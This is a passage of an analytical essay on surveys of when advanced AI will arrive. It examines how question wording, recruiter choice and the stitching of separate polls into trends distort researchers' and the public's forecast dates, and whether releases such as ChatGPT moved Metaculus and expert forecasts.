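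Adamczewski also criticizes how the results are reported. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. People who know the survey secondhand have therefore probably heard that researchers expect machines to outperform humans by the 2040s, but probably not that a nearly identical question in the same survey produced a date in the next century.

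## Experiments on how question wording changes the date

In each wave of its researcher survey, AI Impacts has given random groups of respondents different versions of its questions. Because the groups are random, a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording. The largest of these differences exceed the changes the survey has found over time.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

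In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of the sample about fixed years and the other half, in the same month, about fixed probabilities. The average curve for HLMI reached 50% in 2057 (after 34 years) in the fixed-years half and in 2040 (after 17 years) in the fixed-probabilities half. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two halves equal weight, because the researchers don't know which format is more accurate. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

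(The fixed years for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years away. For the other milestones, the last one was 50 years away. The 40 was a mistake in an early wave, and the team kept it so that the waves would stay comparable.)

The same person can sincerely give conflicting answers to the two formats. Suppose a researcher has no firm view about HLMI. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, she might say 10%, 25% and 50%. Asked when the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, she might say in 5, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers seem reasonable, but the first puts the 50% date 40 years away and the second puts it 20 years away. She would not notice the conflict, because each respondent sees only one format throughout the survey.

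Someone who suspects that HLMI will never arrive can express that doubt in the fixed-year format by giving a low probability for every year. In the other format, they have to name a year in which the chance reaches 90%, unless they think of typing "never".

Data cleaning doesn't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues discarded about 8% of the answers about milestones as incomplete or illogical, which is too few to double the predicted number of years even if nearly all of them came from one half of the respondents.

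"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" treats the effects of question wording as a reason to doubt the accuracy of the forecasts it reports. It cites an extreme example from a 2023 report by Karger, Rosenberg and others, in which college graduates were asked to estimate the existential risk from AI in two ways and gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million. Their estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other unlikely events as examples. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are more used to working with probabilities.

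### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) is much larger. In 2023, random subsets of respondents answered each question, and the 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, 69 years apart. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job too, so the FAOL date should be no later than the HLMI date.

The gap recurred across samples, at 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024. It was much smaller for the 10% dates, which were ten years apart in 2023 (2027 and 2037). Many of the researchers who answered the FAOL question thought full automation almost impossible this century. The gap therefore seems to come largely from these researchers, rather than from everyone giving dates a few decades later.

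Grace and colleagues don't know why the FAOL question produces such late dates, but they suggest several possible reasons.

**Tasks and occupations.** People may picture a task as short and well defined, and an occupation as also including whatever holds the tasks together, such as noticing what needs doing and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. Grace and colleagues add in the preprint of their paper that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks".

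Two results suggest that physical work isn't the main reason. Respondents to the FAOL question each named an existing job they expected to be among the last that could be automated. Computing and mathematics was the most common category (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Researchers also expected that in 17 years AI would be able to wire a new house, five years before it could routinely prove publishable theorems. The broader idea that people see a job as more than a bundle of tasks could still be right, but the survey didn't test it.

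Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and gave a date for that too. To be consistent, they could not give a date for FAOL earlier than their date for that job. People who answered the HLMI question did not do this exercise and may have based their dates on typical tasks.

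This is probably the best explanation, because it would also account for the firm doubters. Anyone who has just thought of one job that machines will never do has to answer that FAOL will never happen. But everyone who was asked about FAOL answered the same earlier questions first, so the survey can't separate the effect of question order from the effect of the word "occupation". AI Impacts could separate the two by asking one random group about FAOL without the earlier questions, and having another group name the hardest task they can think of before forecasting HLMI.

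Both definitions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. According to the preprint, the team's experience of testing the questions suggested that some people may have answered about adoption anyway. If so, the doubters would include people who expect laws or customers to keep humans in some jobs forever. The published paper omits this explanation, and neither version reports data on how respondents understood "feasible".

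Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about FAOL could allow for wars or other disasters that stop AI progress. This can't explain the whole gap between the two dates. Going by Adamczewski's curves, researchers gave FAOL about a 20% chance by 2057, while HLMI had already passed 50% by 2047. For disruption alone to lower 50% to 20%, researchers would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disaster stopping AI progress by 2057.

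Another estimate from the same survey suggests that the FAOL date is the outlier. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If someone had worked in an area for five years and thought it had covered a fifth of the distance, the remaining four-fifths would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The comparison is rough because the projection ignores any acceleration and machines can't do everything until the slowest area reaches human level.

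### Subjective experience under both question types

The question format doesn't always move the 50% date much. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that used both formats with 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The AI researchers had published at the same six venues that AI Impacts used in 2023, and they made up 6% of those invited. The public sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

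Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that subjective experience meant being able to perceive the world and have feelings, such as pleasure and pain, from one's own point of view. One part of each group gave the chance that an AI with this ability existed in 2024, and that one would exist by 2034 and by 2100. After exclusions, this left 265 researchers and 368 members of the public. The rest, 244 researchers and 362 members of the public, named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. These were the median forecasts:

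| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers to compare the formats, and found no significant difference in the dates at which the curves reached 50%. That test seems to have pooled researchers and the public, but the average curves show the effect of format within each group.

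| Average chance by | Researchers, fixed dates | Researchers, fixed probabilities | Public, fixed dates | Public, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 15% | 34% | 18% |
| 2040 | 43% | 38% | 46% | 42% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% | 51% | 54% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% | 64% | 78% |

Straight lines drawn between these points put the researchers' average at 50% in about 2052 with fixed dates and 2049 with fixed probabilities. The public's average reaches 50% in about 2048 with fixed dates and 2047 with fixed probabilities. The format therefore moved the date by roughly three years among researchers and one year among the public. Both differences are in the same direction as the 17-year difference for HLMI, but far smaller.

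Wording has a small effect on the 50% date partly because the curves for the two formats happen to cross in the 2040s. Away from that point, they differ a lot. In both groups, the average chance by 2030 is about twice as high with fixed dates as with the other format, and the chance by 2100 is 11 to 14 points lower. The wording effect in the same data would therefore look large if the main measure were the chance by 2030.

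The fixed-probability format probably pushed up the chances for 2100 because it had no "never" option. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Anyone who believes that can't consistently expect the chance to reach 90% by any year. Yet people in the fixed-probability group had to name a year when it would, and the public's median answer was 2075. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made these forecasts too early. The fixed-date format asked directly about 2024, which may have prompted people to consider that AI might already have experiences.

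A nonsignificant result also doesn't rule out a modest effect. The middle half of the researchers' 50% dates ran from 2034 to 2100, so a difference of several years could easily go undetected. It is also unclear why the effect was so much larger for HLMI, because both the milestone and the fixed dates differed. The fixed dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI and zero, 10 and 76 years ahead for subjective experience.

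Dreksler and colleagues also asked AI researchers and the public to guess the typical answer of each group. These guesses are easy to mistake for forecasts. Both groups forecast 2050 as the year of a 50% chance of subjective experience in AI, but each thought the other would give an earlier year. The public's median guess for the researchers was 2035, and the researchers' guess for the public was 2040. Each group guessed its own group's date correctly.

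When asked for the probability by a fixed date, people misjudged their own group too. Researchers guessed that both the typical researcher and the public would give a 50% chance by 2034, but the actual figures were 25% for researchers and 30% for the public. The public guessed 50% for researchers and 40% for itself. So whether people seemed to know their own group's views depended on the format of the question.

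### Undefined terms, feelings and "already"

The remaining comparisons are weaker evidence because respondents weren't randomly assigned to wordings. The oddest comes from the 2023 AIMS supplement, in which the same sample gave median estimates of two years for AGI and five years for human-level AI, terms that many specialists use almost interchangeably. Respondents may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI for general use, which ChatGPT already was, whereas "human-level" sets a standard that anyone can picture.

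Anthis and colleagues defined only a few terms, to keep the survey easy and to limit the influence of their own wording. They also consider people's differing interpretations part of the public opinion they hope to track. This approach is reasonable for learning what the public associates with AGI, but less so for following expected dates over time.

People are more skeptical when a question requires the AI to have feelings. Dreksler and colleagues asked when AI would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities. Among the public, 59% thought AI already had intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. But 47% thought it would never have positive or negative experiences such as pleasure and pain, and 52% thought it would never have emotions.

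Near the end of the survey, 254 of the researchers estimated the chance that AI systems able to suffer would exist by 2100. Their median was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience. Some of this difference is to be expected, since an AI might have visual experiences without being able to suffer. But the definition of subjective experience had already mentioned pain, so the emphasis on suffering probably contributed too. The researchers had also just been asked whether AI able to suffer was possible at all, and a third had said no.

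Given this skepticism about feelings, the five-year AIMS median for sentience looks surprisingly short, since AIMS defined sentience in terms of happiness and suffering. The median was short partly because respondents could answer that AI was already sentient, and the 20% who did so in 2023 lowered it from ten years to five. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public instead gave a probability that AI already had subjective experience, and the median was only 5%. A person who is unsure can express that doubt with a probability such as 10%, but has to choose between "already" and a later date when the answer must be a single number of years.

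### Wording effects beside changes over time

The table compares each wording effect with the largest change over time in a comparable survey. The closest comparison for subjective experience among the public is the AIMS question about sentience. The other AIMS rows also use that question, because AIMS has published only one set of dates for each of AGI and human-level AI.

| Wording | Who answered | Effect of the wording | Largest change over time |
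|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | Random halves of AI researchers | 17 years later | 13 years earlier (2022–2023) |
| FAOL instead of HLMI | Random subsets of AI researchers | 69 years later | 48 years earlier for FAOL, 13 for HLMI (2022–2023) |
| Subjective experience: fixed dates instead of fixed probabilities | Two groups of AI researchers | About 3 years later | No repeated survey |
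| The same | Two groups of the US public | About 1 year later | 3.5 years earlier (AIMS, 2021–2023) |
| "Human-level AI" instead of "AGI" | The same AIMS sample | 3 years later | 3.5 years earlier (AIMS, 2021–2023) |
| Sentience: "already" counted as zero instead of left out | The same AIMS sample | 5 years earlier | 3.5 years earlier (AIMS, 2021–2023) |
| AI that can suffer instead of AI with subjective experience | AI researchers in the same survey | Chance by 2100 falls from 70% to 40% | No repeated survey |

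Several wording effects are larger than the changes between waves, but those changes can still be real. If asking about fixed years added 17 years to the date in every wave, each date would be off by an unknown amount, but the 13-year change between two waves would still be real. For measuring trends, consistent wording matters more than ideal wording, so AI Impacts was right to keep its mistaken 40-year question.

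However, wording effects can change over time. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date barely moved while the FAOL date moved decades later. Between 2022 and 2023, both dates moved earlier, and the gap between them shrank by 35 years, far more than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved. The shift in both dates is good evidence that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, but the 13-year figure applies only to HLMI, not to their expectations in general.

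The public trend is less certain. The 3.5-year change in AIMS is smaller than the effect of counting the "already" answers, and the survey swapped the codes for "already" and "never" between those two waves. No pollster has repeatedly asked the public a date question in two randomly assigned wordings, so there is no second trend to compare it with.

Pollsters can improve a flawed question without breaking the series by giving a random half of the next sample the old wording and the other half the new one. Answers to the old wording continue the trend, and the difference between the halves measures the effect of the change. The Forecasting Research Institute could have used the same method to measure how much its wording affected LEAP's scenario forecasts.

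## Why separate polls cannot simply be joined into a trend

Few surveys of arrival dates have been repeated, and many pollsters have asked about them only once. Putting these single polls in order of date can produce a misleading trend, as four polls between 2018 and 2026 show.

### Four polls

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults, which serves as a baseline from before most people had heard of large language models. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of this by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to the report's forecasting chapter, *High-level machine intelligence* (GovAI). Zhang and Dafoe also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged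 the curves, as AI Impacts does for researchers. The public's average curve reached 50% in 2026, 35 years before the date researchers gave in 2016 for a stricter milestone.

Of the four surveys, only the Swedish one used a random sample of a whole population. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, sent a paper form to those who hadn't answered online, and received 1,026 responses (25%). They asked whether AI development would produce machines that match people at "all types of jobs", and asked only those who said yes when they expected this to happen.

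According to the paper's abstract, respondents projected this kind of AI "beyond 20 years", but only 5% chose that answer. 72% said it would never happen, and 23% expected it within 20 years. Among those who gave a date, the median was 11–15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents into three groups: optimists (47%), ambivalents (42%) and skeptics (11%). The optimists mostly expected medical advances and better living standards. The ambivalents expected medical advances too, but about two-thirds also expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy and superintelligence beyond human control. The skeptics expected few benefits or harms. The sorting didn't use the question about jobs or any of the dates, so the optimists aren't necessarily people who think advanced AI is close. The ambivalents were much more likely than the optimists to think superintelligence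 would come at all (65% to 11%).

The third poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

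In the most recent polling, Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll.

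The staff result shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Two groups questioned in the same month differed by 52 percentage points, even though they largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought today's AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional.

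### The line through them

Each poll has a figure for a deadline close to 2030, so they can be put in one table.

| Survey | Milestone | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2028 | 54% |
| Sweden, June–October 2024 | All types of jobs | 2029 | 5% |
| US, September–October 2025 | Superhuman AI | 2030 | 49% |
| US, August 2026 | Nobel-level discovery | 2030 | 39% |

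A straight line fitted to these points falls by about two percentage points a year. It would be reasonable to leave out Sweden because it is a different country, and the decline then looks even more convincing, going from 54% to 49% to 39%. Americans would seem to have lost confidence in advanced AI during the years when it improved most.

The apparent trend depends on which polls are compared and whether their results are expressed as waiting times or calendar years. In 2018 the public's 50% date was eight years away, and in 2025 about half expected expert-level AI within two years, so the wait seems to have shrunk by three-quarters. But the corresponding calendar years are 2026 and 2027, only one year apart.

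Even two polls from the same research team can produce a false trend. In July 2017, Zhang and Dafoe ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The median respondent gave a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027. A year later the figure for the same ten-year period was 54%. But the pilot used a different kind of sample and a different milestone, AI with "the intelligence of an average human being".

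Zhang and Dafoe used that pilot to argue that differences in definition don't explain why the public gave earlier dates than researchers. They write that the pilot used the researchers' definition, but the wording they quote describes a milestone far easier to reach than machines outperforming workers at every task. The pilot therefore doesn't rule out that the public would have given later dates under a stricter definition.

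### Chances, shares and "never"

The 54% in the table is a probability, while the other three figures are shares of people. If everyone in 2018 had given a 54% chance by 2028, a poll asking for a date could have found 100% choosing 2028 or earlier, but if everyone had given 46%, it could have found nobody choosing those dates. Answers varied enough that the two measures would probably have been close for 2028. They would have differed more for 2038, because the median chance given for the milestone by then was 70%, but about three-quarters of respondents thought it at least as likely as not.

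Some of the 2018 answers may also not have been forecasts. People with no idea often say "fifty-fifty", and the first deadline respondents saw was ten years away. If many of them did this, the public's curve would pass 50% about ten years after the survey, regardless of when it took place.

The Swedish figure is low largely because so many people said "never". Fors Connolly and colleagues asked respondents to choose between "will" and "will not", with no "don't know", before mentioning any dates. Anyone unsure had to choose one or skip the question, and fewer than a tenth of respondents skipped it. Bryson Gillette offered "never" and "not sure" at the end of a list of dates, and very few people chose "never". In AIMS, too, far fewer people answered "never" when asked for a number of years than when asked whether AI could ever be sentient. Swedes may really be more skeptical than Americans,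 but we can't tell from these two polls by how much.

Fors Connolly and colleagues raise another possible reason, which is that their question about "all types of jobs" resembles the one about full automation of labor. Researchers give much later dates when asked about full automation than when asked about tasks. More Swedish respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than AI that could do every job as well as a person (28%), which suggests that they were reacting to the description of a machine more than ranking machines by difficulty.

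The Future of Life Institute's respondents had also read much more before they answered. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, Bryson Gillette's (2025) report on the poll, reproduces the descriptions. Respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were actively working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers believe superhuman AI could follow it "within months or even weeks". Both statements could make an early date seem more reasonable, and the Swedes had read nothing comparable. The Institute's respondents didn't simply repeat what they had read, though, since few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

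The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) reports that 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know" to Anthropic's questions, depending on the question, and that the researchers excluded these people from the percentages. If the share of "don't know" answers to the Nobel question was in that range, the 39% corresponds to between 31% and 34% of all adults. The employees had no "don't know" option, but they could skip a question.

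None of these adjustments would turn the four figures into a series. Correcting for "don't know" answers is easy, but no one can calculate what the 2018 respondents would have said about a Nobel-level discovery.

### Ipsos and Prolific, in the same two months

Even if two pollsters ask exactly the same question, they could get different answers because they recruited different people. The AIMS researchers measured this effect in November and December 2024 by giving their survey to 1,510 US adults from Prolific as well as to their usual sample from Ipsos and other commercial panels. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for traits such as age, sex and race.

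Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences on 82% of the items. Two of the questions were about whether sentient AI exists and whether it is possible:

| Answer | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists | 17% | 11% |
| It doesn't | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |

In all three AIMS waves since 2021, between 17% and 19% of respondents said that sentient AI exists. Samples from different recruiters in the same two months therefore differed by three times as much as the largest change over three years. If the team had used only Prolific for the 2024 wave, it would have reported a fall from 19% in 2023 to 11%, which would have looked like the public turning against the idea after a year and a half of using chatbots.

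The obvious remedy is to adjust for the differences between the samples. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and far more used to AI. In that group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other sample. Pauketat and colleagues tested how much of the gap between the two samples' averages these differences explained. They used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap into the part expected from the samples' makeup and the part left over.

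They applied it to six indices of attitudes, such as moral concern for AI and perceived threat. Differences in the panels' makeup explained 4% of the gap on moral concern and 8% on support for caution in developing sentient AI. On the other four indices, accounting for makeup widened the gap. For example, people on the commercial panels averaged 45.6 on how much mind they attributed to AI, while those on Prolific averaged 40.6. Based on makeup alone, the Prolific group should have scored about two points higher than the commercial panels. The people on these panels must also differ in some way the survey didn't measure.

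The indices don't include arrival dates, so expected dates might be easier to correct. Experience with AI does seem to matter for them. TecnoAndroid reports that in Anthropic's survey, 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work thought that by 2030 it would manage at least seven of eight listed tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 28% of those who had never tried AI. If one panel had 35 percentage points more regular users than another, and 35 points fewer people who had never tried AI, its overall figure would be about ten points higher, which is as large as the gap between the 2025 and 2026 polls in the table above.

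Pauketat and colleagues treat the commercial panels as the standard and Prolific as the sample that may be inaccurate. That is reasonable for education and income, on which the panels matched the census better. It is less clearly reasonable for the belief that sentient AI exists, because opt-in panels can include people who say yes to almost anything, and some of the 17% could be such people.

### Google Surveys, then Prolific

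In a study at Stony Brook University in New York, Jason Jones and Steven Skiena changed recruiters between survey rounds. They asked nearly 500 US adults in March 2021, and nearly 500 others in April 2023, how much they agreed that AGI is possible to build, that it should be built, and that it should have the same rights as a human. They did not ask when AGI would arrive, but their study is one of the few to measure belief in AGI both before and after ChatGPT's release.

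*Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) reports that people agreed more strongly in 2023 than in the first round that AGI was possible, and disagreed more strongly that it should have human rights. Opinion on whether to build it didn't change significantly. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) explains that the first round used Google Surveys, which Google closed in late 2022, and the second used Prolific. The university calls both samples random and representative, but that description doesn't really fit the second, because Prolific's members are volunteers.

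Such a switch might affect the results, because in the AIMS comparison Prolific's respondents were more likely than those from the other panels to think sentient AI is possible and showed less moral concern for AI. The two significant changes in the Stony Brook study were in the same directions.

The way people came to the questions could have mattered too. Google Surveys often put a question in front of an article that someone wanted to read, so a quick click on any answer would do. People on Prolific have signed up to answer surveys for pay. Suppose that 30% of the first sample and 5% of the second clicked at random, and that everyone else held the same views both times. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), the averages might be:

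| Statement | Attentive people | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | +1.0 | +0.70 | +0.95 |
| AGI should be built | +0.2 | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| AGI should have human rights | −1.0 | −0.70 | −0.95 |

With 500 people in each round, the margin of error on a difference would be around 0.15. The first and third changes would be statistically significant and the second would not, which is the pattern Jones and Skiena found. The numbers are invented, but they show that the whole result could appear without anyone changing their mind.

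We can't be sure that this is what happened. ChatGPT may well have persuaded some people that AGI is possible, and in AIMS the share who thought sentient AI possible rose slightly over the same period, though the rise could be due to chance. The change on rights is more doubtful, because AIMS recruited from commercial panels both times and found that moral concern for AI increased between 2021 and 2023.

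Jones and Skiena planned to repeat the survey in spring 2024 with the 2023 methods, which would make those two rounds comparable. Jones (2024) has since built an automated system that surveys a new group of American adults every day on whether they support further AI development. By 31 May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people, or about 11 a day. One day's figure is mostly noise, but a month's answers come from over 300 people, all recruited and questioned in the same way. A question about arrival dates could run on the same system.

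### When a difference counts as change

Two polls need to meet five conditions before a difference between them is good evidence that expectations changed:

- They describe the same milestone in the same words, after the same introduction and earlier questions.
- They offer the same answers, and the analysts treat "already", "never" and "don't know" in the same way.
- They recruit from the same population by the same method and weight the results to the same traits.
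- The comparison takes account of the time that passed, so that "within five years" doesn't quietly come to mean a later date.
- The difference is larger than the combined sampling error of the two polls.

Similar weighting is the easiest of these to overestimate. Public First (2023) weighted its US poll by age and gender, race, education and state. Morning Consult weighted Anthropic's poll by much the same traits plus income, but neither firm weighted by how much people use AI.

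The follow-up to Anthropic's survey nearly meets all five conditions. Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions between 17 and 24 September 2026, about a month after the first round. The share expecting AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. If the panel behaved like a random sample, sampling error would explain at most two or three points of that rise, because each round had several thousand answers.

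But this answer also changed more than any other. The researchers used the median person's answers to calculate growth in US output in 2030, and that figure barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%. When a survey has many questions, the largest change is likely to be partly due to chance, so the rise is probably real but smaller than five points.

A pollster who has to change recruiters can keep a series comparable by running the poll once through both the old and the new recruiter at the same time. AIMS now has such an overlap. If a future Prolific poll finds that 15% of Americans think sentient AI exists, that result should be compared with Prolific's 11% from 2024. This would show a four-point rise in belief, whereas a comparison with the 17% from the other panels would wrongly show a fall.

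## Whether particular releases or news events moved the dates

To attribute a change in expected dates to an event, a pollster would have to ask the same question just before and just after it, or show news of it to a random half of respondents. Hardly anyone has done either for arrival dates. Most claims that a release changed expectations rest on two survey waves with the release somewhere between them.

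### What happened between the waves

The table lists the fieldwork dates of five pairs of surveys, along with some of the AI news from between the two surveys in each pair. DALL-E 2 is an OpenAI image generator, PaLM is a Google language model, and Gato is a DeepMind system that could chat, caption pictures and play video games.

| Survey | Earlier fieldwork | Later fieldwork | Some of the news in between |
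|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Nov–Dec 2021 | Apr–May 2023 | DALL-E 2, PaLM, Gato, the LaMDA dispute, ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter |
| AI Impacts | June–Aug 2022 | Oct 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter |
| AI Impacts | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | GPT-4o, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model |
| LEAP | Summer 2025 | Apr–May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Aug 2026 | 17–24 Sept 2026 | AI companies' calls for a slowdown, an Anthropic researcher's resignation over extinction risk |

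The AIMS medians and the researchers' dates both moved earlier after ChatGPT came out. But attributing the change to ChatGPT would require some idea of how the dates would have moved without it, and GPT-4 and the pause letter also appeared between the same surveys.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in summer 2022, after DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato, and got almost the same date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as in 2016. Those three systems therefore probably didn't cause the 13-year shift that followed, unless researchers were slow to take them into account. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the most obvious remaining candidates, though a year of ordinary research papers also came out between the 2022 survey and the next one.

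### Metaculus before and after ChatGPT

Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it at any time, so its records show changes that an annual survey would miss. But its forecasters choose to take part, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes them as unusually interested in AI. Their forecasts are therefore not a guide to what the general public expects.

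One Metaculus question asks when developers will announce a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do four specified tasks. These are some of the dates the site has shown for it:

| When the site showed it | Expected date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | 31 |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 |
| 2023 | Between mid-2025 and January 2026 | 2 to 3 |
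| Early 2026 | April 2028 | 2 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, which put the date about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020. The next two come from a comment on the forum post *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported a wait of just over two years on 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 came out. The last row comes from a saved copy of the question's page on Longterm Wiki.

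The 19-year fall in 2020 fits the release of GPT-3 that summer. But by October 2021 the date had moved back out by 15 years, although nothing had obviously set AI back. The commenter wondered whether forecasters had expected an announcement of GPT-4 that hadn't come. Since the date can move this much without a clear cause, a similar fall after a release is weaker evidence that the release caused it.

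ChatGPT also came too late to have started the biggest fall in forecast dates. Metaculus has a harder question about general AI, which includes robotic abilities. Commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted the forecasts for that question and saw the dates move later throughout 2021, then become much earlier. One placed the turning point around December 2021 and couldn't think of a release that would explain it, since DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato all came out in 2022. Another thought the data were too noisy to identify a month. A third saw one very steep drop in early 2022 and little movement afterward, which would mean most of the change came months before ChatGPT.

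For the weaker question, forecasters cited particular systems as reasons for changing their dates. Alexander suggested in April 2022 that a revision had been prompted by DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, a DeepMind result about how much data a model needs. One forecaster had predicted 2034 when the site's date was 2042, and moved to 2026 after Gato was announced. The question requires a single system that both handles language and plays games, and this forecaster had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build one. Gato did both. The eight-year revision therefore came largely from a detail of the question, and needn't mean that the forecaster expected AI as a whole to advance faster.

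The same forecaster admitted to deferring somewhat to the community. If others do too, a few people's reaction to a release can spread through the site and look like many independent changes of mind.

The forecast for the harder question has moved less since GPT-4. Forecasters put the date about 50 years away in 2020 and about ten years away, or roughly 2033, in March 2023. By early 2025 it was 2031, and in February 2026 it was 2033 again, according to 80,000 Hours. The date was about the same after three years of stronger models, perhaps because forecasters already expected models to improve about that fast. A release should move a forecast only if it is better or worse, or comes sooner or later, than the forecaster expected.

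The readers who plotted the decline in 2023 also extended it to see when the forecast arrival date would match the current date. A straight line through all the data gave October 2025, and a line through the data from 2022 onward gave October 31, 2023. Both dates passed with the forecast arrival still years away.

### Forecasters who publish under their own names

The Metaculus date can change because different people are forecasting. That can't happen when the same person publishes several dates, and a number of well-known forecasters have done so:

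- **2023–2024:** Most moved their AGI dates earlier. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, was an exception.
- **2025:** Most of those who revised their dates moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Benjamin Todd moved his earlier.
- **January–April 2026:** Everyone who revised a date moved it earlier.

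Samotsvety, a small group of superforecasters, also made forecasts before and after ChatGPT's release. 80,000 Hours reports that the group's 2023 forecasts put AGI considerably earlier than its 2022 forecasts did, with about a 28% chance by 2030.

This pattern is only rough, because forecasters define AGI differently and some have changed their own definition between forecasts. It also leaves out anyone who saw the same news and did not revise their date. Even if half of the forecasters had kept their dates in early 2026, it would still be true that everyone who revised a date moved it earlier.

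The 2025 reversal counts against the idea that releases pull dates earlier, because AI companies released strong models throughout that year. Those models may have been less impressive than forecasters had come to expect after 2024. LEAP measured the public's small change over roughly the second half of 2025 and early 2026, so that figure could mask any similar reversal among ordinary people.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have explained their revisions in more detail than most. In their forecast update for the second quarter of 2026, they moved their dates slightly earlier, based on trends in how much AI speeds up programmers, how long a task it can complete, and how much money AI companies earn. For example, Anthropic staff had estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later they estimated four times. Kokotajlo and Lifland also judged that AI was advancing at 70–90%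 of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario they had published in April 2025. None of this evidence depends on a single release, although each new model adds a data point.

They also stopped allowing for the chance that governments slow AI down, which some of their earlier forecasts had done. From this update on, all their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as it technically can. This matters when comparing their dates over time, because leaving out a possible slowdown makes a forecaster's date earlier even if their beliefs about the technology haven't changed.

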